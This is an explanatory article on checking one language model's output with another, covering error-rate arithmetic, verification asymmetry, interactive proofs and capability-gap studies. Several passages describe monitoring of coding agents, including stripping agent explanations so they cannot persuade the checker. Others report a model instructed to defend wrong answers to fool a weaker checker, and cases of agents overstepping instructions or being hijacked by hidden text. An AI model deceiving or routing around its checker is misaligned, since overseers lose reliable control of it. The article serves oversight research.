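# Checking One AI Model's Output with Another, and the Question of Who Checks the Checker

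## What a checking model does, and the two ways of pairing it with a generator

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Anyone who relies on its output in bulk needs a way to sort good answers from bad ones, and having a person read everything is slow. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) puts the labour of labelling five models' comments on 366 faulty student programs at about 200 hours.

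People also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of the company's coding assistant, which can ask its user for permission before running a command. In each of 1,053 sessions with paid testers, one request contained a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while a second model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and testers in a mock project have less to lose than the owner of a real one, so people doing careful work may well refuse more often. The company nonetheless made review by the model the default for its individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

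The *generator* is the model whose output is being checked. The *checker* is the model that judges that output; papers also call it a verifier, judge, monitor or critic. Its *verdict* is the decision to accept or reject, sometimes with a score or reasons attached. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines this setup formally. The generator takes a problem x and draws a response r, partly at random, so the same problem can yield different responses. The checker takes the pair (x, r) and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. In the paper's experiments, the checker writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

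Checkers differ in the information they are given. Zhou and colleagues gave theirs no answer key. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges and put the correct answer in the prompt, so much of the judging consisted of comparing two answers. The best judge agreed with an automatic grader 89.55% of the time, which is good for so small a model but doesn't show how well it would judge when nobody knows the answer beforehand.

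Claude Code's checker sees less than the generator, which is an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools and commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but the developers strip out the agent's explanations so that it cannot persuade the checker to approve a command. OpenAI instead gave its code reviewer the whole code repository and the ability to run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that with this access the reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

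### What can follow a rejection

The bluntest response to a rejection is to block the output. Claude Code's checker stops a command before it runs, but it also gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for another way. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one more attempt rather than ending the session. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the system turns to the human. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works similarly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 reached outside the agent's restricted workspace and so went to the checker. The checker refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer route, and in the other three it stopped and asked the user.

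When a generator can produce many candidates, the system may simply discard the ones that the checker rejects. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 responses per problem and kept those that the checker accepted. A better model can instead redo the rejected piece. In *Vanguard* (2026), a small model drafts each step of a task, and a large model writes the step only when the draft fails. Doubtful cases can go to a stronger checker. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a policy that accepts outputs with high scores, rejects those with low scores and refers the rest to a stronger verifier. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade.

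Developers can also use verdicts as a training signal, rewarding the generator for outputs that the checker accepts, so that the checker shapes later outputs as well as sorting present ones. Trębacz and colleagues argue, in their work on code review, that this use calls for a different checker from the one that programmers see. In training, a false alarm is tolerable and a missed error is the thing to avoid. Programmers who get a stream of spurious warnings stop using the tool. For the reviewer that people see, the team therefore wanted findings that maximise

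P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

By this measure, a true remark can have negative value, for example when the reviewer points out a typo in a comment in someone's private research notebook.

### A small checker for a large model, or a large checker for a small one

The generator and checker can be equally capable. OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator, for example, are the same underlying model given different tasks. More often there is a *capability gap*, a difference in general ability, and either the generator or the checker can be the stronger model.

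One reason to check a large model with a smaller one is that it costs less. If every output needs a check, a checker as expensive as the generator could roughly double the bill. Laddha and colleagues write the cost of judging N outputs as N(αB_in + βB), where the judge reads B_in tokens (word fragments) at a price of α each and writes B tokens at a price of β each. A small model lowers both prices. A short verdict also lowers B, and on mathematics problems 8 of the 13 judges that Laddha and colleagues ran both ways did better with ten tokens than with a budget of 8,192.

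Another reason is trust. Developers who suspect that a powerful new model might mislead them will want it overseen by a model they understand better, even if that model is weaker. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies trusted models overseeing stronger, untrusted ones. This research field is called scalable oversight, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Cost and trust lead to the same pairing today, but when prices fall, a firm that picked a small checker to save money can switch to a stronger one. A firm that distrusts the strong model must keep the weaker checker and give up some checking ability, since Trębacz and colleagues found in their auto-review evaluations that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user had intended.

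The opposite pairing, a strong checker over a cheap generator, can improve quality for less than it costs to run the strong model throughout. In *Vanguard*, the large model reads every draft but writes only the steps that fail. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the small model decides when to consult the stronger one. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the company's small model Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% when it could consult the much stronger Opus. The pair cost 85% less per task than the mid-sized Sonnet working alone, though Sonnet scored higher. But Opus may never see a mistake that Haiku does not notice, so the result is weak evidence of what Opus would catch if it had to check everything.

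The terms "verifier" and "LLM-as-a-judge" apply both when a small model grades a large one and when a large model grades a small one. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, "weak" and "strong" describe two verifiers relative to each other, not to the generator. Even a single score can combine both pairings. The judge that scored 89.55% in *SLMJury* has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Laddha and colleagues averaged its score over answers from a generator with 32 billion parameters and another with 8 billion, so the judge was the smaller model in half of its cases and the larger in the other half.

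Evidence that one pairing works does not show that the other does. With a small checker, the doubt is whether it can recognise errors in work it could not have produced. With a strong checker, the doubts are mostly about cost and whether the strong model might as well have done the job itself. Zhou and colleagues also found that checkers detect a weak generator's mistakes more easily than a strong generator's, so a success rate measured on a weak generator will tend to overstate how well a checker will work on a frontier model's output.

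### Catch rate, keep rate and residual error

A checker can fail by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. Its *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, and its *keep rate* is the share of correct outputs it accepts. The user of the system mostly cares about the *residual error*, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

Papers rarely use these words, and they differ on which outcome is "positive". Zhou and colleagues count a correct answer as positive, so a false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejected. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of language models on human rights, a false negative is the opposite failure, a violation that the judge missed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the medical terms sensitivity and specificity, and treats a correct response as positive.

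| Source | "Positive" means | Catch rate appears as | Keep rate appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues; Jain and colleagues | correct or valid output | true negative rate | true positive rate |
| *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* | correct output | specificity | sensitivity |
| Anthropic, on auto mode | dangerous action | 1 − false negative rate | 1 − false positive rate |
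| *UDHRBench* | violation | 1 − false negative rate | 1 − false positive rate |

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right and 200 wrong. A checker with a keep rate of 0.9 and a catch rate of 0.6 then checks all the answers.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

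Before the check, 20% of the answers were wrong. Of the 800 that the checker accepts, 80 are wrong, so the residual error is 10%, half the original rate. The checker also rejects 80 correct answers, which make up two in every five rejections. Those answers are lost if a rejection is final, but if the generator tries again, the mistaken rejections lead to extra attempts instead.

In general, if w is the share of wrong answers at the start, k the keep rate and c the catch rate, then

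residual error = w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)k].

The effect of the check is easier to see in odds. The check multiplies the ratio of wrong to right answers by (1 − c)/k. Here that factor is 0.4/0.9, so a ratio of 1 to 4 becomes 1 to 9. When k and c add up to 1, the factor is 1 and the check leaves the ratio unchanged. This happens with a checker that tosses a coin and with one that accepts everything.

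A checker's overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors remain or how many right answers it rejected. The checker in the example gives the correct verdict on 720 + 120 = 840 of the 1,000 answers, so it is 84% accurate. A checker that accepted all 800 right answers and caught only 40 of the wrong ones would also be 84% accurate, with a residual error of 16.7%. So would a checker that caught all 200 wrong answers and rejected 160 right ones, with a residual error of zero. An accuracy of 84% is also only slightly better than the 80% a checker would get by accepting every answer.

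Jain and colleagues found this with real models. They had 14 language models write feedback on the faulty student programs, had the same 14 judge all of the feedback, and compared the verdicts with human labels for six of the generators. Most of the judges kept over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked respectable because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. On that material, a checker that kept 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for one that approved everything. It would reduce the error rate only from 7.5% to about 6%.

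Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate of the 14, at 53.5%, and the lowest keep rate, at 83.8%. At the same 7.5% error rate, those figures give an accuracy of about 82% and a residual error of about 4.3%, so a buyer who ranked checkers by accuracy would have passed over the one that left the fewest errors. The same arithmetic applies to current systems, but these particular rates may not, because they come from a single task and from models released in mid-2025 or earlier.

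Some developers use a checker to measure a generator instead of filtering its output, and take the share of accepted answers as the generator's accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the formula for that share, which in the present notation is (1 − w)k + w(1 − c). The checker in the example accepts 800 of 1,000 answers, and this 80% happens to equal the generator's true accuracy, even though 160 of the verdicts are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates the accuracy of poor generators and understates that of good ones. With the rates in the example, the change from overstating to understating falls at exactly 80%.

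Published catch rates need careful reading even when the definitions are clear. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones, which gives a keep rate of 99.6% and a catch rate of 83%. The keep rate comes from 10,000 real actions, but the catch rate comes from only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Calculating the residual error also requires knowing how often the agent attempts something dangerous. Catch rates also vary with the kind of error. In synthetic tests, OpenAI's auto-review caught 90.3% of cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of cases in which hidden text had hijacked the agent.

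Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which outputs were actually wrong. Jain and colleagues relied on human experts to identify them. Zhou and colleagues used a program that compares final answers, but it sometimes marked correct answers as wrong, so they added a language model as another grader. The standard they used to evaluate checkers therefore depended partly on a checking model. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) observe in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* that researchers rarely scrutinise the judgements of language models used as graders beyond comparing them with human labels.

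If a model's output should be checked before anyone relies on it, then the checker's verdict, which is also a model's output, seems to need checking too, and so on without end. Where can this chain properly stop?

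## Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it

The regress would be less of a problem if every check demanded less ability than the work it checked. A modest model could then check a powerful one, and something simpler still could check the modest model. People who put a small checker over a large generator rely on the same hope, usually through an argument with four steps:

1. For many tasks, confirming an answer takes less work than finding it.
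2. Less work calls for less capability.
3. A model that checks an answer uses the easier procedure.
4. So a weaker model can check a stronger one.

Researchers call the opening claim *verification asymmetry*. Many papers go from there straight to the conclusion, and most of the trouble lies in between.

### Word problems in 2021

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, gave as one reason to train a separate checker that checking an answer is easier than producing it. They collected 8,500 school problems, each needing two to eight steps of arithmetic. They trained a generator from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, drew 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the checker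 scored highest. With 6 billion parameters in each model, this system slightly beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain they equated with a thirtyfold increase in model size.

That comparison gives the small model 100 attempts and a checker but the large model only one attempt, and the small checker never judged the large model's work. In a separate experiment that varied both sizes, a large generator with a small checker did better than a small generator with a large checker. So small checkers were useful from the start, but Cobbe and colleagues doubted that they were verifying much. They suspected that the checker was "relying on relatively coarse heuristics" to tell one generator's good solutions from its bad ones. When the 6-billion-parameter checker chose among more than 400 solutions, results began to fall, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding a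 wrong solution that fooled it.

### Tasks where an answer is quick to confirm, and tasks where it isn't

One can factor 8,051 by hand by trying each prime in turn until reaching 83, the 23rd prime and the first that divides it. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A sudoku with 30 clues has 51 blank cells, and there are 9^51 ways to fill them. Checking a finished sudoku means looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and making sure that the printed clues are still in place.

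The extra work in producing an answer is the search for it, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains. Anyone who has a checker can also produce answers by testing candidates until one passes. The question known as P versus NP is whether a cleverer method can always avoid that search. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

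Unlike factoring or sudoku, a literature review has no complete statement of what counts as a right answer. Suppose a model reviews the research on a drug and cites 40 papers. A checker can open each paper and see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. But the review may have left out the one large trial that found no effect, and nothing in the text shows that it is missing. To find that trial, the checker has to search the literature again, which is a large part of the work of writing the review.

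In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty on smaller material, giving language models a list of 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". The models judged single words fairly well but were much worse at listing all the words that fit, an example of verification asymmetry. In one family of models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, scores rose with size from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then planted errors in answer keys and had models review them. The models noticed a wrongly added item six to seven times as often as a missing one. After subtracting the models' false alarms on clean keys, the researchers put the detection rate for missing items at 9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero.

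Most of these models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, the gap between judging and listing nearly disappeared on the word lists. This remedy depends on having a short rule that defines the set, and no such rule exists for the papers a review should cite.

A change to a large codebase is harder to check than a sudoku but easier to check than a literature review. A single input that crashes the program proves that the change is faulty. To show that the change is sound, however, a checker would have to consider every input and all the other code that depends on the altered lines, and most of that code doesn't appear in the change itself. This is presumably why OpenAI's code reviewer did better once it could see the whole repository.

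Programmers usually settle for a set of tests, but writing them is harder than it looks. The models that Chen and colleagues tested were good at judging whether a program was correct, yet the test suites they wrote accepted only 19–42% of correct programs. The models chose inputs that could expose bugs, but they often got the expected outputs wrong, because finding the right output means solving the problem for that input. When the researchers replaced the expected outputs with those of a program known to be correct, the suites still caught 94% of the wrong programs and rejected few correct ones.

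| Task | What shows that an answer is wrong | What shows that an answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring | one multiplication | the same multiplication |
| Sudoku | one repeated digit or altered clue | 27 groups of cells and the clues |
| Code change | one input on which the program fails | every input, or a proof |
| Literature review | one missing paper or unsupported citation | a fresh search |

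For code and reviews, a checker can have excellent grounds for rejecting an output but only weak grounds for accepting one. The errors that remain after checking depend on which outputs it accepts.

Plain factual questions give a checker even less help. Someone who doesn't know the year of a treaty can't confirm a proposed date just by looking at it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Qwen-2 models showed no gap between answering and checking on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. The paper attributes this result to how well the models had already covered those facts, and argues that the gap exists for factual tasks too. It also cites work on other tasks where models generate better than they verify.

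### Less computation and less understanding

*Hard2Verify* (2025) makes the common argument that, because checking is easier than producing, checkers may not need to be as powerful as the generators they check. Its evidence comes from three models that wrote solutions to hard, open-ended mathematics problems. Human annotators marked every step, and each model then graded its own steps. All three models matched the annotators' marks on a larger share of steps than they had got right.

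The comparison is less informative than it seems because agreement, like overall accuracy, can be high without any real checking. If only 30% of the steps are right, a checker that rejects everything will agree with the annotators 70% of the time, far above the 30% score for producing the steps. Each model also graded its own work, so the experiment doesn't test whether a weaker model could have checked it.

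Other papers argue from complexity theory. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that checking is easier than generating for language models, reasoning that most people believe P ≠ NP and that language models agree with most people. This wouldn't follow even if P ≠ NP. The conjecture is about how running time grows with the size of a problem, and the checker in the theory is a program that already contains the right procedure. A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't show whether a particular small model has that procedure.

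*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares an argument to a route through a network, from what is given to what is to be proved. The generator has to find the whole route, while the checker only has to confirm that each link exists. This is right if the checker can recognise a link. Anyone can do that on a road map, but in mathematics recognising a single link may require understanding a whole theory.

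Nobody can write the solutions of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 using only whole numbers, the four operations of arithmetic and roots. A mathematician can prove this in one line by stating that the equation's Galois group is S₅, which is not solvable. Checking that line takes an expert far less work than discovering Galois theory. A reader who has never heard of a Galois group cannot check it, but can ask for a longer proof that builds up the theory from the beginning. With enough expansion, the proof becomes very long, but its steps are so small that a proof kernel, a simple program that applies fixed rules of logic, can confirm them all. A checker can often replace understanding with computation in this way, but somebody has to write the long proof, which reduces or eliminates the work saved by checking an answer instead of producing it.

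In some recent simulations, the checker seems to have lacked the understanding it needed. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, had Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 answer questions while the smaller Haiku 4.5 challenged it and then gave a verdict. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers unchanged and 32% of the wrong ones. Of Sonnet's first answers to those harder questions, 81% were wrong, compared with 85% of those Haiku accepted unchanged. The difference could be due to chance, but at best the check did not help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to test difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

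When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5's answers to the same questions, it accepted 73% of the right ones and 37% of the wrong ones. Both models differ from the earlier pair, so the improvement can't be credited to the checker alone. Still, a useful check is evidently possible on these questions.

### What a model does when it checks

Even a model that could follow the easier procedure might not use it. The best evidence that a model can learn to check without learning to solve comes from Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. An implicit reward model is a checker that consists of a language model's own probabilities. For a problem x and an answer y, its score is

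r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model would write y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that it would have done so before training, and β is a positive constant. An answer scores highly if training has made it more likely. Since the same model can write answers, it seems that teaching it to score right answers highly must also teach it to produce them. On a task where producing answers is hard, learning to check would then be hard as well.

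Razin and colleagues proved that a model can score every right answer at least δ higher than every wrong one even if training has multiplied its total chance of writing a right answer by no more than e^(δ/β). This is possible because the score depends on a ratio of two probabilities, which can be large even when both are tiny. If the untrained model would write a right answer once in a billion attempts, and e^(δ/β) is 10, the trained model can rank all the right answers above all the wrong ones and still write a right answer at most once in 100 million attempts.

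The researchers tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. There is no known fast general method for finding one, but checking a proposed route only requires looking up whether each link in it exists. They trained Pythia-1B, a small model with a billion parameters, on pairs of proposed routes in which only one was a true cycle. On new networks, the model scored the true cycle higher in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had to write routes itself, it didn't produce a single correct cycle, even for networks it had seen in training, so it wasn't telling the routes apart by solving the problem and comparing.

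The checker here does something easier than solving the problem, but the case is about as favourable as one could design. Checking a route requires no concepts beyond the list of links, and the model had trained on labelled examples of exactly that check. The theorem shows that a suitable model exists, but not that training will usually find it. The paper's main finding is that implicit reward models rely heavily on the particular words in an answer, and tend to rank answers less accurately than a checker with a separate scoring component when the text is paraphrased or translated. A model can avoid the hard procedure and still end up with a superficial one, much as Cobbe and colleagues suspected theirs had.

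General-purpose models that haven't been trained for one kind of check often check an answer by solving the problem themselves. Zhou and colleagues read their checkers' reasoning and found that the checkers tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the one under review, so a checker's own mistake could lead it to reject a correct answer. Some developers instruct checkers to solve the problem again. *ODSA* (2026) gives the checker a final answer without the working and tells it to substitute the answer back into the problem, look for a counterexample and try the boundary cases. These steps take advantage of checking being easier than solving, but the checker must then also solve the problem itself before accepting the answer. In *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, the checking models re-derive results by another method where they can.

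A checker that solves the problem itself may expose an error that looks plausible on the page. But checking is then as hard as producing the answer, so a weak checker loses the advantage it was supposed to have. If it accepts only answers that match its own, it may catch most wrong ones, provided that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the generator, but on a problem that it solves three times in ten, it will reject a right answer seven times in ten.

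### Random questions to a stronger prover

Theoretical computer science offers a much stronger case for weak checkers. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*, in which a checker with limited computing time questions a generator with unlimited computing power, called the prover. The prover may try to deceive the checker, but the checker picks its questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them.

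An interactive proof must have two properties. *Soundness* means that the checker will accept a false claim only with some small probability, whatever the prover does. *Completeness* means that the checker will very probably accept a true claim from an honest prover. These correspond to a high catch rate and a high keep rate, but they hold for every claim. A catch rate from a benchmark is an average over the errors in that benchmark.

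Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a simple check in the 1970s that shows where the power of random questions comes from. A prover multiplies two square tables of numbers, A and B, and claims that the product is C. The checker then proceeds as follows:

1. It takes delivery of C, which the prover can no longer change.
2. It tosses a coin for each column of C and writes down the results as a list r of zeros and ones.
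3. It multiplies B by r and then A by the outcome. Separately, it multiplies C by r.
4. If the two results differ, it rejects. If they agree, it repeats the test with new coin tosses until it has seen enough.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover claims a product C that has 51 in place of 50. If the coins give r = (0, 1), then B times r is (6, 8), and A times that is (22, 50), but C times r is (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. It would also reject C with r = (1, 1), but would miss the error with (1, 0) or (0, 0). One round therefore catches this error half the time, and Freivalds showed that it catches any wrong product, of any size, at least half the time. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the textbook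 method of multiplying takes a billion multiplications, while ten rounds of the test take about 30 million.

Here the prover only has to supply C. A checker that can question the prover over several rounds can verify far more. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such a checker, limited to polynomial time, can verify any claim that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory. As far as anyone knows, many of these claims have no short written proof.

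The test works because half of all possible questions would reveal an error in a single cell of C. Few ordinary claims have errors that show up so often. Zhang and colleagues consider a person who checks a language model by questioning it. In their example, the model's claim is that a conference timetable has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser lists all the requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the timetable breaks at least one of J requirements, each draw has at least a 1/J chance of exposing the conflict.

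People also misread things, and the paper allows for it. Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. Then a false claim passes the check as actually performed with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by this number after every pass. The organiser rejects the claim after a single failure and accepts it when the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the organiser accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

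For Freivalds' test, q is 1/2, and with error-free checking five passes are enough to bring δ down to 5%. A timetable with 100 requirements, checked by an organiser who is right nine times in ten, needs more than 300 passes, according to the paper. The organiser would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 comparisons and, if the slips are independent, misses a given conflict only one time in a hundred. Random questions save effort only if the claim is in a form where any error is likely to show up wherever the checker looks.

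A longer review also gives a true claim more chances to be wrongly rejected, since the model may cite the wrong record or a tired person may misread the right one. Zhang and colleagues assume figures for human reliability and compare a person multiplying two tables in full with a person performing five rounds of Freivalds' test. Compared with full multiplication, the five rounds lower the bound on accepting a false product from 6.2% to 3.3%, but they also lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a true one from 93.8% to 91.1%. These figures illustrate the theory, as no people were tested.

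For the guarantee to hold, the claim must be definitely true or false and stay fixed during the questioning, and somebody must be able to show that each check has a known chance of exposing it if it is false. A claim that a literature review is complete fails the last condition, because nobody has the full list of papers to sample at random. Replacing the person with a second language model doesn't help either, because the guarantee then requires a limit on how often that model passes false claims under *every* strategy of the prover, and a benchmark average can't supply one. When Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions, Haiku accepted 6.1% of them, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its checker was a smaller model. Those rates are fairly low, but they cover only two sets of instructions, and a model that is more capable or better trained to deceive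 might succeed much more often.

### Narrower questions

Developers can get some of the same benefit by giving the checker a narrower task. In an early example, *CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a small model to check a large model's answers to factual questions. The large model reads five passages, writes an answer and cites the passages that support it. The small model then answers the same question from the cited passages alone. If the two answers share enough wording, the system accepts the large model's answer. Otherwise it keeps the statements that both answers support, fetches more passages and has the large model try again, for up to four rounds.

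The checker in CaLM solves the problem again, but in a much easier version, with the evidence already picked out. A small checker may even work better than a large one. If a citation is missing, a large model can still reach the same answer from memory, which hides the problem, whereas a small model is more likely to give a different answer. On QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many answers, the average score for correctness and citations was 24.6 without a check, 26.7 with a 7-billion-parameter checker, 27.5 with a 13-billion-parameter checker, and 26.4 with a 70-billion-parameter checker from the same family as the 13-billion one. Scores did not rise steadily as the checker got smaller, and differences of about a point between models of that period are weak evidence for any rule about size.

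The effect of narrowing the question is clearer. When Hsu and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter checker all the passages the large model had read, instead of only the cited ones, the score fell to 25.6, so about two thirds of the improvement had come from the restriction. The restriction also means that an acceptance indicates only that the cited passages support the answer. Those passages may be wrong, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that both models may invent the same thing.

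For code, a checker can show that an answer is wrong by finding one input on which the program fails. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the checker examines a program without access to the official tests. Along with its verdict, it has to submit a short script that prints one input meant to make the program fail. An external judge then checks that input and runs the program on the official tests. If the program fails on the checker's input, the rejection no longer depends on trusting the checker. An acceptance still does, because not finding such an input is weak evidence that none exists.

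Splitting a large question into small ones also means having to combine the verdicts. When the physics system in *Solver Agent* sends a single step for review, the checker sees only that step and the earlier results it cites. Another check works backward through the complete solution, from the answer to the problem, partly to find missing steps. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments in which human judges each saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

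So the four-step argument does hold for some work. A weaker model can often tell whether a given passage supports a given sentence, or run a program on a suspicious input. But someone first has to decide which passages and inputs matter, and evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests that models are considerably worse at making such lists than at working through them.

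## How the capability gap changes what a checker catches

The share of errors a checker catches depends on both its own ability and which model made the errors. Zhou and colleagues measured both effects by having each of 15 models check the work of all 15, including its own, which gives 225 pairings of generator and checker. Fourteen were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the fifteenth was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

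The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad questions; 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college-level knowledge; and 901 problems that call for reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers measured a model's ability by the share of its attempts that were right, and a problem's difficulty by the average share of right attempts at it across all 15 models. From each set of 64 attempts, they drew eight for checking, four right and four wrong where the model had produced enough of each.

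They measured each checker's overall performance by *balanced accuracy*, the average of its keep rate and its catch rate. A checker that accepts everything scores 0.5, no matter how rare errors are.

### Harder problems lower the keep rate

The keep rate rose steadily as problems got easier, in every model family and all three subject areas, but the catch rate showed no clear trend. The likely reason is that these checkers tend to compare an answer with their own solution, which is more often wrong on a hard problem.

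In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob returns a ball of the colour he received, and two of his six balls have that colour, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models, got this right. GPT-4o also counted two suitable balls out of six, but then gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

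Zhou and colleagues estimated how often this happens by having GPT-4.1-mini read the reasoning behind GPT-4o's wrongful rejections. On hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of those rejections. The rest had some other cause, or contained a mistake that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

On the hardest reasoning problems, some checkers did worse than a coin toss. This can happen when a question has only a few possible answers. Suppose there are three options and the checker always picks a wrong one. It will reject every right answer. If the generator's wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, the checker will also accept half of them because they match its own, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.25. The effect did not appear on open-ended mathematics problems, where two models are much less likely to reach the same wrong answer by chance.

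### Stronger generators lower the catch rate

The generator's strength had only a mild effect on the keep rate, which was mostly above 0.7 and came close to 1 for the strongest generators. The catch rate, however, fell sharply as generators got stronger. As a checker of mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so the decline did not arise simply because stronger generators failed on different problems. It appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly all the checkers.

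Suppose Qwen2.5-72B keeps 95% of the right answers from both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. Its check then cuts the ratio of wrong to right answers by about two thirds for Llama-3.1-8B but only an eighth for Qwen3-32B. If the weaker model starts out wrong 40% of the time and the stronger one 10%, checking lowers those rates to 18% and 9%. The stronger model's output is still more reliable, but the check contributes almost nothing to that.

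Zhou and colleagues explain this by saying that weak models make errors that are visible in the solution itself. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had to find the probability that two numbers chosen at random from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that a 2 and an odd prime add up to an odd number, but a few lines later it counted that case among the even sums and concluded that the probability was 100%, when it is 13/18. A checker can reject this solution for contradicting itself, without knowing the right answer. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case at the start and then reason correctly from there to a wrong conclusion.

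The researchers tested this by having GPT-4.1-mini look through wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing conclusions. The share of answers with such flaws fell as the generators got stronger. But GPT-4.1-mini was itself a checker, and if it too misses a larger share of the flaws in a strong model's work, some of the apparent decline is due to undercounting.

Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the fall in the catch rate. When the key is wrong, a strong generator's right answer counts as an error, and a checker that accepts it seems to have missed something. A weak generator's answer to the same problem is more likely to be actually wrong. Restricting the comparison to problems that every generator sometimes fails makes this worse, because every generator will seem to fail a problem whose key is wrong. Wrong keys would have to be very common to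 produce a drop from 68% to 17%, so the effect is probably real, though perhaps smaller than measured.

### When a better checker helps

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems were also better checkers, and the relationship was roughly linear, but it varied considerably with problem difficulty.

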